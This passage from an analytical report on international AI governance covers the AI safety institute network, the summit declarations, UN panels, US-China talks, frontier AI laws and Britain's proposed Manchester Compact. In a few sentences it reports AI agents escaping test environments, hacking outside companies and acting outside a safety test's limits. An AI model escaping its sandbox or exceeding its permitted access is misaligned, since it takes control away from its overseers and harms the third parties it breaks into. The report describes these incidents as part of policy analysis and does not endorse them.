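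The network of AI safety institutes has done more substantive work. Its founding members, Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Their technical staff run the same tests on the same models and compare results. Their first exercise, on a Meta model, showed that small differences in method could change the outcome, which matters for any treaty that would rely on test scores. At the end of 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, leaving out the word "safety".

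British and American testers have had the most practical effect because developers let them examine models, sometimes before release. They have also tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3. But the network itself has no authority to demand access to a model or delay its release.

### The summits and who refused to sign

The summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 produced the first statement on frontier AI that both the United States and China accepted. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result a major diplomatic achievement because Britain had persuaded Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign as well. The governments also backed an international scientific report on AI safety, which is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and has appeared regularly since.

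At the same summit, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. China was not part of that agreement. It was more practical than the general text that 28 countries signed at the summit. The two texts are a good comparison of depth and breadth because the hosts, dates, politics and level of alarm were the same. But companies took months to start giving Britain access to their models, so the practical text was also slow to change what they did.

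In Seoul six months later, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risks before the Paris summit. China attended but did not sign. The signatories had not set the thresholds by the end of the Paris summit.

The Paris statement of February 2025 focused more on inclusion and sustainability than on severe risks. About 60 countries signed, including China and India. The United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance had warned in Paris against excessive regulation, while the British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security.

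The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 won back the United States, a critical state, by containing nothing it objected to. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration by the summit's last day, and the total later passed 90. The declaration contained no concrete commitments. MeriTalk, an American publication on government technology, notes that its emphasis on "industry-led voluntary measures" fits the Trump administration's position. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records that American officials argued for AI sovereignty and rejected global governance at the same summit.

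### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly has produced more AI texts than any other forum. In 2024 it adopted two resolutions without a vote, first an American one on safe and trustworthy AI and then a Chinese one on helping countries build their own capacity. A resolution of August 2025 created two lasting bodies, an independent scientific panel of forty experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which it scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists all three resolutions among the steps towards a UN-centred system.

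The resolution limits the panel and the dialogue to civilian uses of AI. The panel reports on evidence without recommending policy, and the dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs, so no government has to accept a text. That made them easy to create, but states later disagreed over the panel's members. In the Assembly's vote on them in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

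Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and China could split standards, and that new mechanisms such as the UN panel could lack substance. The panel may still be useful, because a shared account of what models can do would help rivals agree on when a danger has become serious. In a stag hunt, whether each side holds back depends on how serious it believes the danger is.

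States without frontier developers tried to move faster when leaders gathered in New York in September 2026. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the measures they wanted as binding. The countries came from Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia, but did not include the United States or China, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). The call is much more demanding than the New Delhi declaration, but it mostly targets companies in countries that did not join it, so the signatories gave up little by making it.

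Trump responded within two days, telling the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In the same debate, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, and French President Emmanuel Macron wanted countries to be able to audit the models they use.

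### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no further rounds took place under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had been planning to give AI that control, so the agreement required little of either, but it is still the clearest AI norm that both have accepted in their own names.

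Presidents Trump and Xi met again in September 2026, during Xi's first state visit to the United States since 2015. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* advised low expectations because earlier talks had produced little but frustration and the two sides had different priorities, politics and business models. Trump had just written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advised low expectations but cautioned against ruling out progress by the two leaders. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) had been more pessimistic in July.

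One modest proposal is for the two governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Both countries have had such incidents. American models broke into outside companies during the summer, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted outside the limits of a safety test, according to the German Marshall Fund. A precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about an accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation. Alerts would not limit anyone's progress, but a government would have to admit that one of its leading companies had lost control of a model, and might fear that the details would help a rival's hackers.

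The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, asked the Security Council on 23 September for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, and Altman asked for secure channels to pass on threats and weaknesses, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The OECD's count shows the need for a common definition and shared reporting, because it relies on news reports. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite its data, in which recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Part of that increase comes from greater press coverage, and the count would miss an escape that a company kept to itself.

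The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced a promise of nuclear talks, but neither it nor the September visit led to a joint limit on frontier AI. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Bloomberg reported, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Chatham House had concluded in March that both governments put national advantage ahead of cooperation.

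### How pledges became law

Legislatures with authority over developers, or over a market that developers want access to, have made safety commitments legally binding, which the summits could not do. Safety frameworks are the clearest example. Anthropic published the first one voluntarily in September 2023, the Seoul signatories made publishing one an expected practice, and lawmakers then made it a legal requirement.

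| Law | In force | What large developers must do | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, penalties from August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | Testing by the Commission, limits on sale, fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Civil penalties of up to $1 million a violation |
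| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | The first state law to require such audits |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the duties in New York and California, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audits. European lawmakers agreed the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, before the Seoul commitments, so the law does not come directly from them. Its detailed code of practice, published in July 2025, does build on the companies' frameworks. Most leading developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that did not sign still have to follow the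 Act.

These laws require little beyond what the leading companies had already promised, and each company still writes its own framework. But a developer in California that ignores its published framework now breaks the law, whereas one that ignored its Seoul promise faced only criticism. A company covered by both California's and New York's laws will have to meet New York's stricter 72-hour deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so one state legislature could regulate four leading developers without any other government's agreement.

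California's law also shows that a norm can outlast a change of government when it does not depend on one president. Biden's order on AI safety required developers to report their largest training runs to the federal government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. California passed its law eight months later. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but New York and Illinois have still gone ahead with theirs.

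China regulates its developers too. Under 2023 measures, companies must pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public, and since 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. The assessments focus more on the content a model produces than on what it might help someone do, so they are not the testing norm, but they show that Beijing is willing to make a company wait for approval.

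The first serious test of enforcement will come in Europe. The Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters carried. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. The cases also make the reporting norm harder to sustain, since a company that sees rivals investigated after disclosing incidents has a reason to keep quiet about its own. Aviation regulators address this problem by protecting people who report mistakes promptly, but no frontier AI law yet offers developers much similar protection.

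### Whether broader agreements have been shallower

AI agreements with more members have mostly been weaker. No agreement in the first table with more than twenty members has outside checking. The summit declarations grew from 28 countries to more than 90 while their content moved from catastrophic risks to voluntary initiatives. That trend could simply reflect the change of government in Washington, but the two texts from Bletchley, which predate that change, show the same pattern.

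Small groups have not reliably produced deep agreements, though. The Dumfries principles came from a handful of companies and contain no commitments that anyone could check. The dialogue between the United States and China, the smallest group of all, has produced only one promise, which requires little of either country. Making a group smaller does not help if it still includes the least willing party, as any pact between those two countries does.

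Despite their number, the EU's 27 countries have the strongest rules on frontier developers anywhere, because they already had a parliament, an executive and a court that could adopt and enforce a law without unanimous consent. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is also binding, but it is weaker because its members can choose how to apply it to private companies. The strength of AI agreements has depended more on whether somebody can enforce them and whether the critical state is willing to cooperate than on the number of signatures.

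### How the agreements do on the durability questions

The developers and governments able to breach AI safety norms have accepted the weaker ones. Every leading American developer signed the Seoul commitments, and both the United States and China endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi texts. Acceptance is less consistent for norms with substantive requirements. Few Chinese developers have joined the international framework pledges, and Meta did not sign the European code.

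The record of compliance under pressure is poor but short. Companies weakened their own frameworks when they feared that rivals would not follow, and the governments that promised shared risk thresholds never produced them. OpenAI's September pause is the best counterexample.

The strongest result is the spread of safety frameworks. Within about two years of the first one, twelve companies had published frameworks, and the EU and California had written the idea into their rules. New York and Illinois followed. This looks like a small norm cascade, though it ran from companies to legislatures, and states with no frontier developer contributed little to it.

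No AI agreement has yet been through a war between its members, but several have been through elections. American participation in the summits lapsed at Paris and resumed at New Delhi on American terms. The US testing institute dropped "safety" from its name but kept testing models. The only major federal duty on developers ended in a day, though the state laws survived.

### The Manchester Compact

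Britain is about to try again with a forum that falls between a club and a broad coalition. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that people will always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

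1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI is a force for good, useful for science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second guardrail is a reporting norm and the third is close to a testing norm. The first is closest to a norm on pace, because a developer that could not tell when a model was going wrong would presumably have to stop. But Burnham did not propose a limit, and the guardrails could be read as goals that every developer already claims to share.

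A warning from Britain's AI Security Institute prompted the announcement. Its leaders wrote to Burnham on 29 November that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and that no reliable evidence shows current techniques can keep more capable systems safe. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports their evidence that companies already use AI heavily to build AI. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. If the letter is right, no developer can yet meet the first guardrail for its most capable models, and a serious version of that rule would be very demanding.

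The G20 suits the purpose in that it includes the United States and China without being limited to them. Its members are nineteen countries, the EU and the African Union, and through the two unions the governments of nearly a hundred countries have some voice in it. G20 members host well over 82 per cent of the world's AI computing. But Taiwan has no seat and the Netherlands has one only through the EU, so the makers of the most important chips and chip-making machines would not be directly represented.

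The G20 works by consensus and its texts are not binding, but some have led to lasting institutions. In 2009, after the financial crisis, its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which reviews whether members carry out agreed banking rules. The 15 per cent minimum tax on large companies that the G20 endorsed in 2021 is a less encouraging example. More than 130 countries backed it, but Trump declared on returning to office that it had no force in the United States, and by June 2025 the other G7 members had accepted an exemption for American companies. A Manchester Compact with a similar exemption would not bind the developers it was meant to cover.

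In 2026, under the American presidency, all G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles, which favour regulating AI sector by sector and avoiding new regulatory agencies. Leaders are due to adopt them at their December summit near Miami. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which G20 ministers issued in North Carolina in September, opens with productivity and industry. A proposal for a new international regulator would probably fail in the G20. Shared rules for reporting incidents, and tests that existing institutes could run, need not conflict with the Carolina Principles. The AI Security Institute plans to publish draft standards before the Miami summit.

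Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports Burnham's claim that Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China make it an "honest broker". Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) agrees that the presidency gives Britain a chance to lead, but argues that it needs both the United States and China on board. In October, Chatham House researchers had argued in *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) that Britain should help middle powers cooperate. The two views are compatible if middle powers prepare a text that the United States and China then accept, but not if Britain spends its presidency collecting signatures from countries that already agree, as the 21 governments did in September.

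The United States could accept part of the compact with few concessions. Its leading companies have promised to hire outside auditors, and the reporting duty in New York's law is likely to be as strict as anything the G20 would write. China would have to concede more, because its companies are not yet subject to outside testing for severe risks. It might still agree if the testers included Chinese experts and the compact did not endorse American chip controls. The compact's depth would depend on whether the final text sets a deadline for reporting incidents and names a body with the right to examine models. If it does neither, the compact will resemble the New Delhi declaration but have fewer signatories.

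The British government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although some in Parliament want stronger oversight at home. This order makes the compact more important to Britain. California legislated first, and its law was in force a little over two years after the Bletchley summit. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a British law could give the AI Security Institute a legal right to test at least one leading developer's models while the G20 is still negotiating.
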